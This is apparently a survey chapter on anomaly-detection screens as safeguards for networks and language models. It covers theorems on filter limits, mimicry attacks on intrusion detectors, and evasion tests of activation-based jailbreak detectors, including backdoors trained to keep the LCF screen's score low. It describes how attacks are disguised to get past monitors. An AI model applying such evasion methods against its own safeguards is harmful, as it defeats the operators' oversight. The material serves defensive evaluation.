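Tramèr's theorem ignores how much computation a detector needs, but saving computation is the main reason for using a light screen. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, a filter much faster than the model it protects cannot recognise every prompt that would make the model produce something harmful. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. Producing the adversarial prompts takes about as much computation as producing the harmless ones.

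The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors in parallel. The filter's developer may query the model during training, but the finished filter lacks full access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues defend the speed gap on practical grounds, arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it and would raise the same question about trust.

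They also prove that prompt filters can fail even when allowed much more computation, if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance through a shared secret key. For filters that check replies, they construct a case in which a filter fails even though it runs for longer than the model. In that case, it is extremely hard to compute whether a reply is harmful, so the result matters most where nobody can judge the consequences of an answer by reading it.

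These theorems prove that there are models for which such filters fail, which is a narrower result than the conclusion Ball and colleagues draw, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that exploited a seemingly theoretical flaw to take more than 60 million dollars. That is a fair reason not to promise that a prompt filter that uses little compute will catch everything, but it gives no estimate of how often such a filter fails on an existing model. The theorems also do not settle what a probe can detect, because they cover filters that are faster than the model and lack access to its internals, while a probe reads activations the model has already computed.

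Two members of that team later studied when a single attack can defeat a whole class of defenders. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) defines a transferable attack as one that every defender within a computing limit mostly answers wrongly and flags about as often as natural inputs. This corresponds to the row of the worked example where attack scores have the same mean as harmless ones. The alternative is a defence that works against every attacker within a computing limit, even if the operator publishes all of it except some private randomness. Such a defence either answers each attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

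For classification tasks that a modest amount of computation can learn, Gluch and colleagues prove that at least one of two things always exists: an attack that defeats every weaker defender, or a defence that holds off every weaker attacker. The stronger side needs roughly the square of the weaker side's computing power. Ignoring constants, a side with a million units of computation could therefore beat any opponent with well under a thousand. Gluch and colleagues regard either case as good news, because a defender for whom no defence exists can stop looking for one. The theorem does not determine which case applies to a particular safeguard.

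The proof does not work for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text. It relies on flagging an input when two labellers disagree, and disagreement signals an error only if there is a single correct label. Using several advanced cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind in which attackers can defeat every published model of limited size, but cannot defeat a defender who does further computation after receiving the input. They connect this with experiments in which reasoning models became harder to attack when given more time on each query, although the benefit shrank or disappeared in some conditions, such as when the attacker could make the model reason less.

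The task is artificial, but the mechanism resembles the second layer of a cascade, which also does extra work on an input after it arrives. The second layer does this only if the screen has flagged the input.

### Raising the cost of an attack

None of these theorems measures how often attacks succeed in practice. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states that its own theorem, an impossibility result about policies for model outputs, sets no lower bound above zero on a detector's average error and does not determine how likely or expensive a successful attack is. A defender can accept every result above and still run a screen because it makes attacks harder. The paper adds that a record of past successes is not enough to support a claim to cover unanticipated forms of deception.

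A screen can help even when mimicry lowers its recall, because rewriting an attack to look normal may stop it from working. In the worked example, about 9% of the original attacks pass the screen, and about 74% pass after attackers rewrite them to lower the mean score to 1. Suppose every original attack that passes succeeds. Rewriting raises the attacker's chance of success per attempt only if more than about 12% of the rewritten attacks still work. If only 5% do, a rewritten attack succeeds less than half as often as an original one.

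An attacker may care more about alarms than about attempts. If attempts are independent, the original attacks need about 11 tries on average for one success and set off about 10 alarms. The rewritten attacks, at 5% effectiveness, need about 27 tries but set off only about 7 alarms. Which is better for the attacker depends on how the operator responds to alarms. If a few alarms lead to a closed account, either approach could lose the attacker accounts. If the operator only blocks the flagged message, an automated attacker can keep trying.

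An attacker who can practise on a copy of the screen and the model has a much easier task, because failed attempts on the copy raise no alarms. The attacker may also be able to reuse one working input many times, which spreads the effort of finding it over many attacks. The defender's formal guarantees are also limited. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) explains that one well-known guarantee for a prompt defence covers only attacks that stop working when a few of their characters change. An attack that works through its meaning may not have that weakness.

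## Intrusion detection: traffic logs against evasion experiments

The theorems don't show how well anomaly screens perform on real systems. Network security researchers have studied this question the longest and have two kinds of evidence. Some ran detectors on traffic from ordinary servers, where putting an anomaly screen in front of a signature classifier looked efficient. Others succeeded in disguising attacks to get past a detector. Both sets of results can be correct because they involved different attackers.

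### A cascade for web servers

Tombini and colleagues proposed a serial cascade for web servers that sorts requests into three classes. An anomaly component checks every request and labels those it recognises as safe "normal". The rest go to a signature component, which labels requests that match a known attack "intrusive". It labels the remaining requests "unqualified", because the system can't identify them as either attacks or safe requests.

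The unqualified class lets the operator find and investigate a new attack if it looks unusual. ADAM's stricter rule prevented this.

Tombini and colleagues call their anomaly component "drastic" and their signature component "sensitive". This probably means that the anomaly component passes only requests it can confidently recognise, while the signature component can use broad patterns because it receives few harmless requests that might match by accident. They report that the arrangement gives the operator a better diagnosis of each event, with fewer false alarms and fewer unqualified events.

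These benefit the person who handles the alarms. As in any serial cascade, a known attack that looks normal never reaches the signature component, so the design depends on everything the anomaly component labels safe actually being safe.

An operator could check this by having people read the requests that passed. Suppose a log contains 50 attacks, the anomaly component flags all of them, and a careful review of the remaining traffic finds no others. If the 50 are a random sample of the attacks the server faces, the operator can be 95% confident that recall is above about 94%. That would be good evidence about attackers like those in the log, but no evidence about attackers who behave differently.

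Few operators have even that much, because real traffic arrives without labels. Hervé Debar, one of Tombini's co-authors, wrote *Security Operations & Incident Management* (2021), a chapter of the computer security reference work CyBOK. The chapter explains that running a detector on real traffic improves the estimate of its false-positive rate, since real traffic contains oddities that the developers never thought of, but does not support an estimate of missed attacks. According to CyBOK, certification is based on evaluation, so unsurprisingly, intrusion detection systems generally aren't certified.

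Artificial traffic comes with labels but can mislead in other ways. CyBOK gives the example of the Lincoln Lab/KDD data, the field's most commonly used test set. Its makers generated the attacks and the normal traffic by different processes, which left obvious differences in session duration and in a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. These differences do not normally appear on a working network, but learning algorithms tended to pick them up, which biased measurements of how well they detected attacks.

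### An attack rebuilt to satisfy a monitor

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied the kind of attacker that a traffic log may not contain. They chose a monitor called pH because it was the only system of its type whose full source code they could obtain.

pH watches a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, for example, or to connect to a network. During training, pH builds a database of the runs of six consecutive calls that the program makes in normal use. Afterwards, any run of six that the database does not allow counts as a mismatch. pH raises an alarm when mismatches accumulate and also slows the program down, doubling the delay with each further mismatch among the last 128 calls.

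The idea works well against an attacker who takes no precautions. A mail program under an intruder's control will probably open files, accept connections and start other programs in an order that never occurs when it is handling mail. But pH checks only the order of the calls, not details such as which file a program opened.

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how pH works, since the code of any widely used detector will eventually leak. They also assumed that the attacker can predict most of pH's database, because machines with the same operating system and configuration should produce similar ones. Their last assumption was that the attacker can take control of the program without setting off the monitor. This does not always hold, but it is realistic for a common class of software flaws, where the takeover involves no system calls and only the later harm does.

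They trained pH for two days on a file-transfer server handling hundreds of large downloads. Then they picked an existing attack on the server, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it. A search program then looked for a sequence of calls that would achieve the attack's goal and that pH would accept.

The search found nothing at first. Three of the calls in the original attack could not be reached through any sequence in the database, so every version that used them would cause a mismatch. Wagner and Soto then replaced the original aim of opening an interactive session on the machine with another that they judged similarly harmful and that did not need those calls. This time the program found a sequence with no mismatches. Each search took less than a second, and the whole process took a few hours with the tool.

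An attack sequence without mismatches defeats pH at every threshold because its score is already the lowest possible. Even if the operator set pH to raise an alarm at a single mismatch and accepted all the resulting false alarms, pH would still miss the disguised attack.

Wagner and Soto did not build a working attack. They checked the disguised sequence with a separate program, stide, which confirmed that the database would accept it. They tested one monitor, one server program and one attack, and did not test a newer version of pH that compared runs of nine calls. Their training also covered a narrow range of server activity. A server with more varied duties would have produced a larger database, and because pH accepts whatever is in the database, more training can only give an attacker more sequences to choose from.

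The failed first search counts in pH's favour because the monitor made one form of the attack impossible to hide and forced the attacker to use another. The protection this gives depends on how much less harmful the remaining options are, and Wagner and Soto thought they were not much less harmful in this case.

### Packets with normal statistics

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) studied a related kind of mimicry against monitors of incoming network traffic. Its target was PAYL, an anomaly detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. PAYL keeps separate profiles for different services and packet lengths, and flags packets whose byte frequencies differ too much from the profile. A more detailed version counts pairs of bytes.

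Designers of anomaly detectors had good reason to be optimistic at the time. Many attackers used polymorphism, which makes each copy of an attack look different so that no fixed signature matches. But the copies still tended to contain bytes that are rare in normal traffic, so the anomaly detector PAYL could catch simple polymorphic attacks that a signature classifier might miss. In a blending attack, each copy must also have the byte statistics of normal traffic.

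Fogla and colleagues assumed an attacker who already controls a machine that exchanges ordinary traffic with the target. The attacker knows which detector protects the target, perhaps from purchasing records or by trial and error, and knows how that detector learns. The attacker can therefore build an approximate copy of the detector's profile from the traffic between the two machines. The attacker doesn't know the exact threshold, but can estimate it from the false alarm rate that operators usually tolerate.

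Under these conditions, Fogla and colleagues report that a suitably disguised real attack could evade both the single-byte and byte-pair versions of PAYL. They also found that their method evaded byte-frequency detectors much better than an earlier public tool that tried to imitate normal frequencies.

They attribute the weakness to the speed at which monitors must work. Normal traffic has a lot of structure and meaning, but a monitor on a fast network has time to examine only a little of it, such as packet sizes and byte frequencies. An attack therefore has to look normal only in what the monitor measures. Operators of AI safeguards limit the computation in their first layer for the same reason, although a language model's activations carry far more information than byte counts.

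The attacker may not need much normal traffic either. Fogla and colleagues point out that an attack perfectly matching the statistics of a single normal packet would in theory pass, if that packet did not itself cause a false alarm. When the match is imperfect, a larger sample helps by making the copied profile more accurate.

The disguise is meant only to evade checks on byte statistics, however. Other detectors look for executable code inside a packet or for the structure of known worms, and Fogla and colleagues note that several of these might still catch a blended attack unless the attacker combined it with other techniques. Their result therefore applies to systems that check only byte statistics.

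### How hard the matching is

*Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) examines whether a program, given an attack and a detector, can automatically produce blended versions of the attack, or whether, as a defender might hope, finding a good disguise takes too much computation. The paper describes detectors as finite-state automata, simple machines that read a packet one byte at a time and move between a fixed set of states. PAYL and several other detectors of the period fit this description because automata are fast enough for busy networks.

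Fogla and Lee proved that finding the disguise that best matches the normal profile is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The search against pH was easier because its running time grows only polynomially.

The proof protects the defender less than it seems to. An attacker needs only a match that falls below the threshold, not the best one, and NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so typical ones may still be easy. Fogla and Lee showed how to translate the problem into standard forms that good general-purpose solvers can use to find near-optimal disguises. A simpler method that improves a disguise step by step finds approximate solutions very efficiently. Their experiments on both versions of PAYL supported the analysis.

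Some attacks cannot be disguised. Parts of an attack must keep a certain form to work, and Fogla and Lee note that if those parts alone differ from the normal profile by more than the threshold allows, no blending attack can succeed. Whether a detector can be evaded therefore depends on the attack. They suggest that defenders run the same analysis on their own detectors to find which attacks would pass, then change the detectors to stop them while keeping false alarms low.

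### Why logs and experiments disagree

Attackers prepare for the defences they expect. In 2006, according to Fogla and colleagues, most intrusion detection and anti-virus systems relied on signatures. The polymorphic tools of the time therefore made copies of an attack look different from each other, but made little effort to make them look normal. An anomaly screen would show high recall on a log full of such attacks, but mainly because the attackers had adapted to a different kind of detector.

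The attack that Wagner and Soto chose shows how adaptation can spread among attackers. It included steps for escaping a common restriction that confines a program to one part of the file system. The same code appeared in many other attack scripts aimed at unrelated flaws, and Wagner and Soto suspected that the scripts' writers had copied it. An attacker who ran such a script could get past the restriction without understanding it or knowing whether the target used it. Wagner and Soto expected evasion code to spread in the same way if an evadable anomaly detector became popular, which would make the detector ineffective.

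A detector's record before deployment can therefore be accurate and still predict poorly how the detector will perform afterward. Attackers have no reason to imitate an ordinary web server's normal requests unless a monitor is checking for differences. Once an operator installs such a monitor and lets it decide what passes, attackers have a reason to imitate normal traffic. An operator who cites the log as grounds for trusting unflagged requests also has to argue that attackers will not discover the monitor or will not respond to it, and the log contains no evidence on either point.

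The experiments have the opposite weakness. The attacker had knowledge of the detector, access to representative data and time to prepare, but the experiments did not measure how many real attackers have all three, so an operator cannot use them to estimate what share of current attacks get through. They show that a detector's recall on known attacks does not carry over to an attacker who meets those conditions. Meeting them took no exceptional resources, as Wagner and Soto needed a few hours and similar machines to study.

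An operator's actual recall will probably lie between the two results. Traffic logs are more informative when a monitor protects an obscure system from opportunists than when it protects a widely used service from people who can test it repeatedly.

### More detailed models of normal

An attack has to look normal only in the respects that a monitor measures, so an obvious response is to measure more of them. pH ignored the details of each system call, and Wagner and Soto found that almost every comparable monitor did too. A monitor that also checked which file a program opened would leave an intruder fewer ways to hide. Even a complete record of system calls would not reveal every attack, since a compromised mail program could change the wording of messages without making an unusual call. Wagner and Soto thought that an attacker could do little damage to the rest of the machine this way.

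Fogla and Lee describe a web server detector from Christopher Kruegel's research group that applies six models to each request. The models cover the request's length, characters, grammar, the set of values it uses, and which attributes are present and in what order. An attack that matches normal character frequencies might still have an abnormal length or structure. Such detectors all assume, as Kruegel (2005) set out, that attacks differ from normal behaviour in ways that can be expressed quantitatively or qualitatively. Adding models makes this assumption more plausible because they check more ways in which an attack could differ.

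Adding models does not rule out mimicry. Fogla and Lee showed that most of the six models can be merged into a single automaton of the type they analysed, with length handled separately, so the same search applies. However, they ran experiments only on PAYL, and it is quite possible that a disguise satisfying all six models at once would be rarer or would weaken the attack.

After the early mimicry attacks on system-call monitors, researchers added information to the monitors from the call stack, the record of which parts of a program are waiting for others to finish. This lets a monitor check where in the program a call came from as well as what preceded it. Fogla and Lee report that other researchers then described a more advanced mimicry attack that could also evade monitors that use the call stack.

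More detailed models also take more resources to run and maintain. CyBOK warns that a model of normal behaviour suits a particular use, and sometimes only a particular installation. New services and upgrades disturb the model, so the operator has to test it again. The more aspects of behaviour a model covers, the more likely a harmless upgrade is to change one of them.

### Adding another detector

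Another reply is to put a different detector where the attacker's disguise may not work. For web applications, Vigna, Valeur and colleagues (2009) connected anomaly detectors in a chain. When a later detector finds an anomaly that the web request detector missed, it sends that information back so the web request detector can update its models and stop similar requests before they reach the application. Unlike a serial cascade like the one Tombini and colleagues proposed, this design has the later detector examine traffic that the earlier one passed.

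Vigna and colleagues acknowledge that chaining anomaly detectors may flag more harmless requests as well as catch more attacks. Their remedy is to run several copies of the website with different levels of access to sensitive data and use the anomaly score to decide which copy handles a request, so a false alarm need not lead to a refusal. But the operator has to maintain several servers, and the scheme presumably gives the most access to requests that look most normal, which would include those of a successful mimic.

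Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle (2007) used a second detector to remove false alarms. Their system compares alarms about incoming traffic with the service's outgoing traffic. If an alarm about a request coincides with unusual outgoing traffic, the alarm is more likely to be real. In their benchmarks, this removed 50% to 100% of false alarms.

This check can't catch an attack that raised no alarm at the input, but it can help indirectly by allowing a lower alarm threshold. In the previous section's worked example, recall against the reworked attacks was about 26% at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose a check on the output removed half of the false alarms and never dismissed a real one. The operator could then flag 10% of harmless inputs for the same final number of false alarms. Recall would rise to about 39%, so most of the reworked attacks would still pass.

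Monitoring the output of every connection could catch more attacks, since an attacker who has made a request look normal may have less control over how the server's response looks, and harm may be harder to hide there. The operator would then have to examine all outgoing traffic and handle the additional false alarms, which would give up part of the saving that justified the cascade.

### Keeping the model of normal secret

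The attackers in these experiments could work out what their detector classified as normal. Wagner and Soto argued that hiding the detector's code to prevent this is unreliable because code leaks, and Fogla and colleagues likewise refused to assume that an operator can keep the choice of detector secret. Cryptographers solved a similar problem by publishing the method and keeping secret only a short key, which the owner can replace if someone discovers it.

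KIDS, a keyed intrusion detection system published in 2010, applied this idea to anomaly detection. Both its model of normal traffic and the score it gives a packet depend on a secret key. Unlike the attackers of PAYL, an attacker who has the program and a sample of normal traffic but lacks the key cannot build an accurate copy of the profile and does not know which features of the traffic to imitate.

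The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015), Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues found that an attacker who can send test requests to KIDS and learn how it responds can recover the key with a small number of them. They concluded that KIDS does not provide the security its designers claimed. Replacing the key would not help for long if the attacker could repeat the process, and each replacement would require a new model because the model depends on the key.

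Keeping a monitor's workings secret can still slow down an attacker who gets no response, such as when the monitor only records suspicious traffic for later review. This conflicts with using the monitor to stop attacks as they happen, because the sender learns from a visible refusal which side of the threshold the request fell on.

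## Laboratory tests of anomaly screens for language models

Anomaly screens for language models have developed much as network monitors did. Early screens measured a single statistic of a prompt, and attackers soon produced prompts for which that statistic was normal. Newer screens measure thousands of numbers inside the model. Three papers from 2026 that propose such screens also report deliberate attempts to defeat them, with very different results.

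### Perplexity filters

A language model estimates the probability of each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity combines these estimates into a measure of how surprising a whole text is. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)]

where *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives the *i*-th token after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity filter flags prompts above a threshold. It is an anomaly screen of the most direct kind, because its score is an estimate of how improbable the text is, adjusted for length.

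In 2023, researchers published automated attacks that added a string of characters to a harmful request. The search program chose the string only for its effect on the model, so it usually looked like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of such prompts, meaning how unpredictable the text was to the model. They found very high values, even though the ordinary text in a prompt lowers its overall score. For example, if a 20-token question with a perplexity of 20 comes before 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316. But many kinds of harmless prompt also scored high. Alon and Kamfonas reduced these false alarms by training a classifier on perplexity and prompt length with labelled attacks, which made their filter partly a signature classifier.

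Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also tested perplexity filters. One version scored a prompt in short windows, because an average over a long prompt can hide a short garbled passage. They found that the attack programs of the time had trouble producing text that was both fluent and effective, but this left open whether such text existed.

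People had been writing jailbreaks in ordinary prose from the start, and later attack programs also produced readable text. A perplexity filter measures how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request in plain English can be as predictable as a harmless one. The filter still catches attackers who don't try to make their prompts fluent. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* notes that prompts optimised only to make a model comply still tend to have high perplexity and unusual activations.

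### Distance from harmless activations

Activations seemed a better place to look because they reflect what the model makes of a prompt as well as how the prompt reads. The standard measure of how far a set of activations lies from normal takes its name from the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new input and *μ* is their average over harmless inputs. The matrix Σ records how much each activation varies among harmless inputs and which ones vary together. If the activations are uncorrelated, the formula divides each activation's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The screen is therefore most sensitive to activations that barely change among harmless inputs. A difference of 1 is only a tenth of a standard deviation for an activation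 with a standard deviation of 10, but it is ten standard deviations for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared this measure with a more elaborate screen of their own. The screen first passes the activations of one layer through a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that re-expresses them as 16,384 features, very few of which are active for any one input. It then groups harmless examples with similar features into 50 to 200 clusters. A new input's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the few dozen or few hundred features most often active on harmless data. The screen reads the activations at the end of the model's reply, so it can withhold a harmful reply only after the model has generated it.

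The test used about 206,000 harmless examples per model, a fifth of them held back for evaluation, and about 314,000 unsafe ones, which included requests for harmful content, toxic language, and prompts from eight attack methods. On LLaMA3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the screen had an average AUROC of 0.937 and the Mahalanobis measure 0.913. At a 5% false-positive rate, the screen's recall was 46% and the Mahalanobis measure's was 41%. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 91%, but its labels covered the same kinds of harm as the test, and Chen and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound. Both screens missed more than half of the unsafe examples, even though the examples were fixed and no attacker had adapted to the screens.

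Chen and colleagues also tested the screen on two collections of harmless text on subjects unlike anything in the training data. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless examples, the screen flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. An operator facing that many false alarms would probably raise the threshold and miss more attacks, a risk that Chen and colleagues also mention.

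They reduced the problem by rescaling the scores cluster by cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,000) and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. False positives on the new subjects fell to at most about 4%. Recall rose from at most 30% to between 68% and 98%, measured this time on all unsafe examples pooled rather than averaged over the three kinds. But the adjustment relies on labelled attacks, and the improvement may not extend to attacks unlike those examples.

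Without rescaling, a single threshold can be too high for some clusters and too low for others. On LLaMA3-8B, 98 clusters contained at least ten harmless examples, and in 71 of them the threshold was higher than every harmless example's score. An attack in one of those 71 clusters can be more unusual than any harmless example there and still raise no alarm. In seven other clusters, the same threshold flagged more than half of the harmless examples.

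### An attack that never aimed at the screen

Chen and colleagues next used their screen to guard LLaMA3-8B and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B against an existing automated attack. The attacker had full access to the guarded model but tried only to stop it from refusing, without taking the anomaly score into account. Out of 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 49 with LLaMA3-8B and 47 with Qwen2-1.5B. The screen flagged none of the 50 on either model.

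Zero flags in 50 trials is compatible with a true recall of up to about 6%. Chen and colleagues do not state the false-positive rate of the threshold they used here. If they used the 5% threshold from their main experiment, one would expect about 23 flags at the recall measured on LLaMA3-8B, and two or three from 50 harmless inputs.

The attack therefore passed the screen without the attacker trying to make it look normal. Keeping the screen secret would not have helped the operator, because the attacker used no knowledge of it. In this respect the result is worse for the defender than the results against pH and PAYL, where the attacker had to learn what the monitor treated as normal.

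Chen and colleagues had expected their screen to fail. They attribute the gap between their two tests to the weakness of AUROC described earlier. That weakness does not explain how the attack escaped detection, because nobody had designed the attack to get low anomaly scores. Once persuaded not to refuse, a model may answer in its usual helpful manner, so its activations at the end of the reply would resemble those after any helpful answer. The experiment did not test this explanation.

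More harmless data would not necessarily solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their fitted screen classifies harmless inputs nearly the same way as an ideal version built from their exact distribution. The ideal version's ability to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones depends on the harmful inputs, which the theorem does not cover. The researchers therefore claim only that the screen detects new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to it, and they advise against using it in place of a supervised safeguard.

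### Attackers who know the detector

The paper on the anomaly screen MTK tests a more demanding case, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and a full copy of the detector. It first tests four earlier detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a direction associated with refusals. HSF is a small classifier on the model's last layer. SaP learns the boundaries of a safe region in one layer. GradSafe examines gradients, which describe how the model's output would respond to small changes in its parameters.

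For each detector, they used 200 harmless prompts to choose a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The test set had 1,000 prompts, half harmless and half from an attack redesigned to evade that detector. The table compares the results with recall on the standard version of the same attack.

| Detector | Recall, standard attack | Recall, adapted attack on Llama2-7B | Recall, adapted attack on Vicuna-7B |
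|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

Against the four earlier detectors, the adapted attacks still obtained the forbidden answer in 57% to 81% of cases on Llama2-7B and in 81% to 92% on Vicuna-7B. MTK's developers attribute SaP's failure to the size of its safe region. An activation vector has thousands of entries, so an attacker can satisfy every boundary and still have many ways to vary the prompt.

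The same paper lists all four of these detectors as needing jailbreak examples for training, so they are not anomaly screens in the sense used here. Their failure is evidence that reading activations gives a detector no special protection against an attacker who can read them too. It does not show a weakness specific to modelling normal inputs.

The developers supply MTK with a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. MTK tracks the ranks of the nearest harmless prompts among all 1,600.

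Ranks are hard to attack directly because they change in jumps, and automated attacks of this kind need a smooth slope to follow towards a better score. The developers therefore designed three substitute targets that should push a prompt towards harmless neighbours, and tried each at nine strengths on Llama2-7B. Recall ranged from 29% to 100% over the 27 combinations, and at the setting with 29% recall the attack worked only 21% of the time. With one of the targets, anything beyond mild pressure to evade made the attack fail almost completely, and MTK still flagged the resulting prompts. Defenders hope for this trade-off, in which a prompt that looks more normal also does less harm.

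MTK's developers combine the two measures by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks missed. On Llama2-7B, with the setting that gave the chosen attack its highest success rate, this is 0.72 × 0.24, or about 17%. The product equals the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection only if detection and success are independent. If every missed attack succeeded, the true share would be 24%, and if the missed attacks were mostly ones that failed, it could be close to zero. The highest product across the 27 combinations was 19%, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for the four earlier detectors on the two models.

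MTK clearly did better than the other detectors, but it was also harder to attack in these tests, because attackers could target the other detectors' scores directly and MTK's only indirectly. Recall also varied erratically with the settings, for example from 95% at one strength to 71% at the next, so small differences in the results probably mean little. Tramèr's review of image detectors is a reason to be cautious about any defence tested mainly by its own designers. MTK's developers acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep activations close to those of harmless prompts at every layer.

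A 5% false-positive rate may also be too high for an operator to accept. In one of the developers' tests on the standard attack, MTK's recall fell from 93% at that rate to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. The two other detectors in that comparison, HSF and HiddenDetect, caught 12% and 3% of attacks at 0.1%. Even that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

Harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods, add to the false alarms. HSF flagged 32% of such prompts at a threshold that flagged about 5% of ordinary ones, and MTK flagged 2%. A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts were of this kind, so the developers gave the other detectors similar examples to learn from. False alarms mostly fell, but so did recall, which dropped from 73% to 41% for SaP.

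### An attacker who trains the model

The attackers described so far could change only what they sent to the model. An attacker who controls a model's training can also change how the model processes an input, and therefore the activations that a screen reads. Usually the attacker installs a backdoor, training the model to behave normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, and then publishes the model for others to use. Backdoors are less of a risk for a company that trains its own models and protects them well than for one that downloads a model from the internet, but both companies face hostile prompts.

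*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests a screen called LCF against both types of attacker. LCF measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next as the model reads the input. It compares each change with the changes seen on 200 harmless examples, dividing by the normal variation of each activation. LCF ignores correlations at this stage because 200 examples are far too few to estimate how thousands of activations vary together. It then combines the layer scores, which number only 28 to 48 depending on the model, using the full Mahalanobis formula with a statistical correction for the small sample. If the combined distance exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message before the model has produced any text.

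The main test covered 56 combinations of a model, a backdoor and a task on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On two of the models, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs passed the screen on average. The average was 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.8% on the largest model, but Min and colleagues emphasise lower figures of 4.2% and 1.3%, which exclude one combination for each model. In both excluded combinations, the tampered model misbehaved even without the trigger. Triggered and clean inputs therefore produced nearly the same activations, which left the screen little to detect, and over three quarters of the triggered inputs passed.

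LCF's recall on ordinary hostile prompts to untampered models varied with the kind of attack and the model. It flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks, 62% to 100% of a milder family, and about 66% to 99% of automatically generated attack strings. Min and colleagues also tested harmful requests without jailbreak wording, and LCF flagged only 27% of them on Llama-3-8B. On that model, the screen evidently responded more to strange phrasing than to the harm requested, though a model would normally refuse many of these direct requests anyway.

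The screen raised many false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%, but the average was between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests, depending on the model, and reached 22% in the jailbreak tests. The calibration examples also have to match the intended use, because general instructions did not work as a baseline for e-mail or programming questions.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole detector and trained the backdoor to keep LCF's score low on triggered inputs. Min and colleagues tested three such backdoors on Llama-3-8B, all for a single task, and varied how much weight the training gave to evasion. At a weight of 1, no triggered inputs got past the screen. At a weight of 2, 15.5% got past for the first backdoor, 2% for the second and none for the third. At a weight of 5, the third backdoor's share rose to 76.5%, while the other two rose only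 to 16.5% and 4%.

Min and colleagues suggest that those two had reached a limit, and that any stronger pressure would stop the backdoors from activating reliably. That would be a real drawback for the attacker, similar to the one in the MTK experiments. But an attacker can choose among backdoors, and one that succeeds three times in four is enough. The weights are also specific to this training procedure, so "moderate" pressure here does not correspond to any level of effort or skill in a real attacker.

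The result provides little evidence about attackers who can only send prompts. They cannot retrain the model to hide their attacks, but they can try many inputs against a fixed model and screen. Min and colleagues leave adaptive prompts to future work.

### Reading many layers at once

LCF and MTK both combine information from layers throughout the model, and both held up better under attack than most detectors that rely on one or a few layers. This is to be expected, because an attacker can evade a screen that monitors one layer by keeping that layer normal and letting the harmful processing show elsewhere. To evade a screen that monitors every layer, an input has to look normal in all of them and still produce the harmful result.

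The most direct evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who also trained backdoors against a version of LCF that reads a single layer. Between 35% and 98.5% of triggered inputs got past it. Against the full version, the range was 0% to 76.5%, and only the one backdoor at the highest pressure exceeded 17%. The detector and the backdoors were otherwise alike, so the extra layers probably explain the difference.

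MTK provides weaker support for the idea because it differs from its rivals in several ways at once, and its use of ranks may matter as much as its use of many layers. In an ordinary AUROC comparison, a version that read only the deeper half of the model still did well with roughly half the computation, but this does not show how that version would perform against an attacker who knew which layers it skipped.

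Choosing a single good layer is difficult even without an adaptive attacker. Min and colleagues found that the largest disturbances occurred in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for instructions hidden in documents, and mostly in later layers for backdoors. The best layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from the 3rd to the 45th, depending on the model and attack. Chen and colleagues' screen reads only one layer. On LLaMA3-8B, its AUROC against automated attacks was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24, although they had chosen the other settings for layer 25, which may exaggerate the gap.

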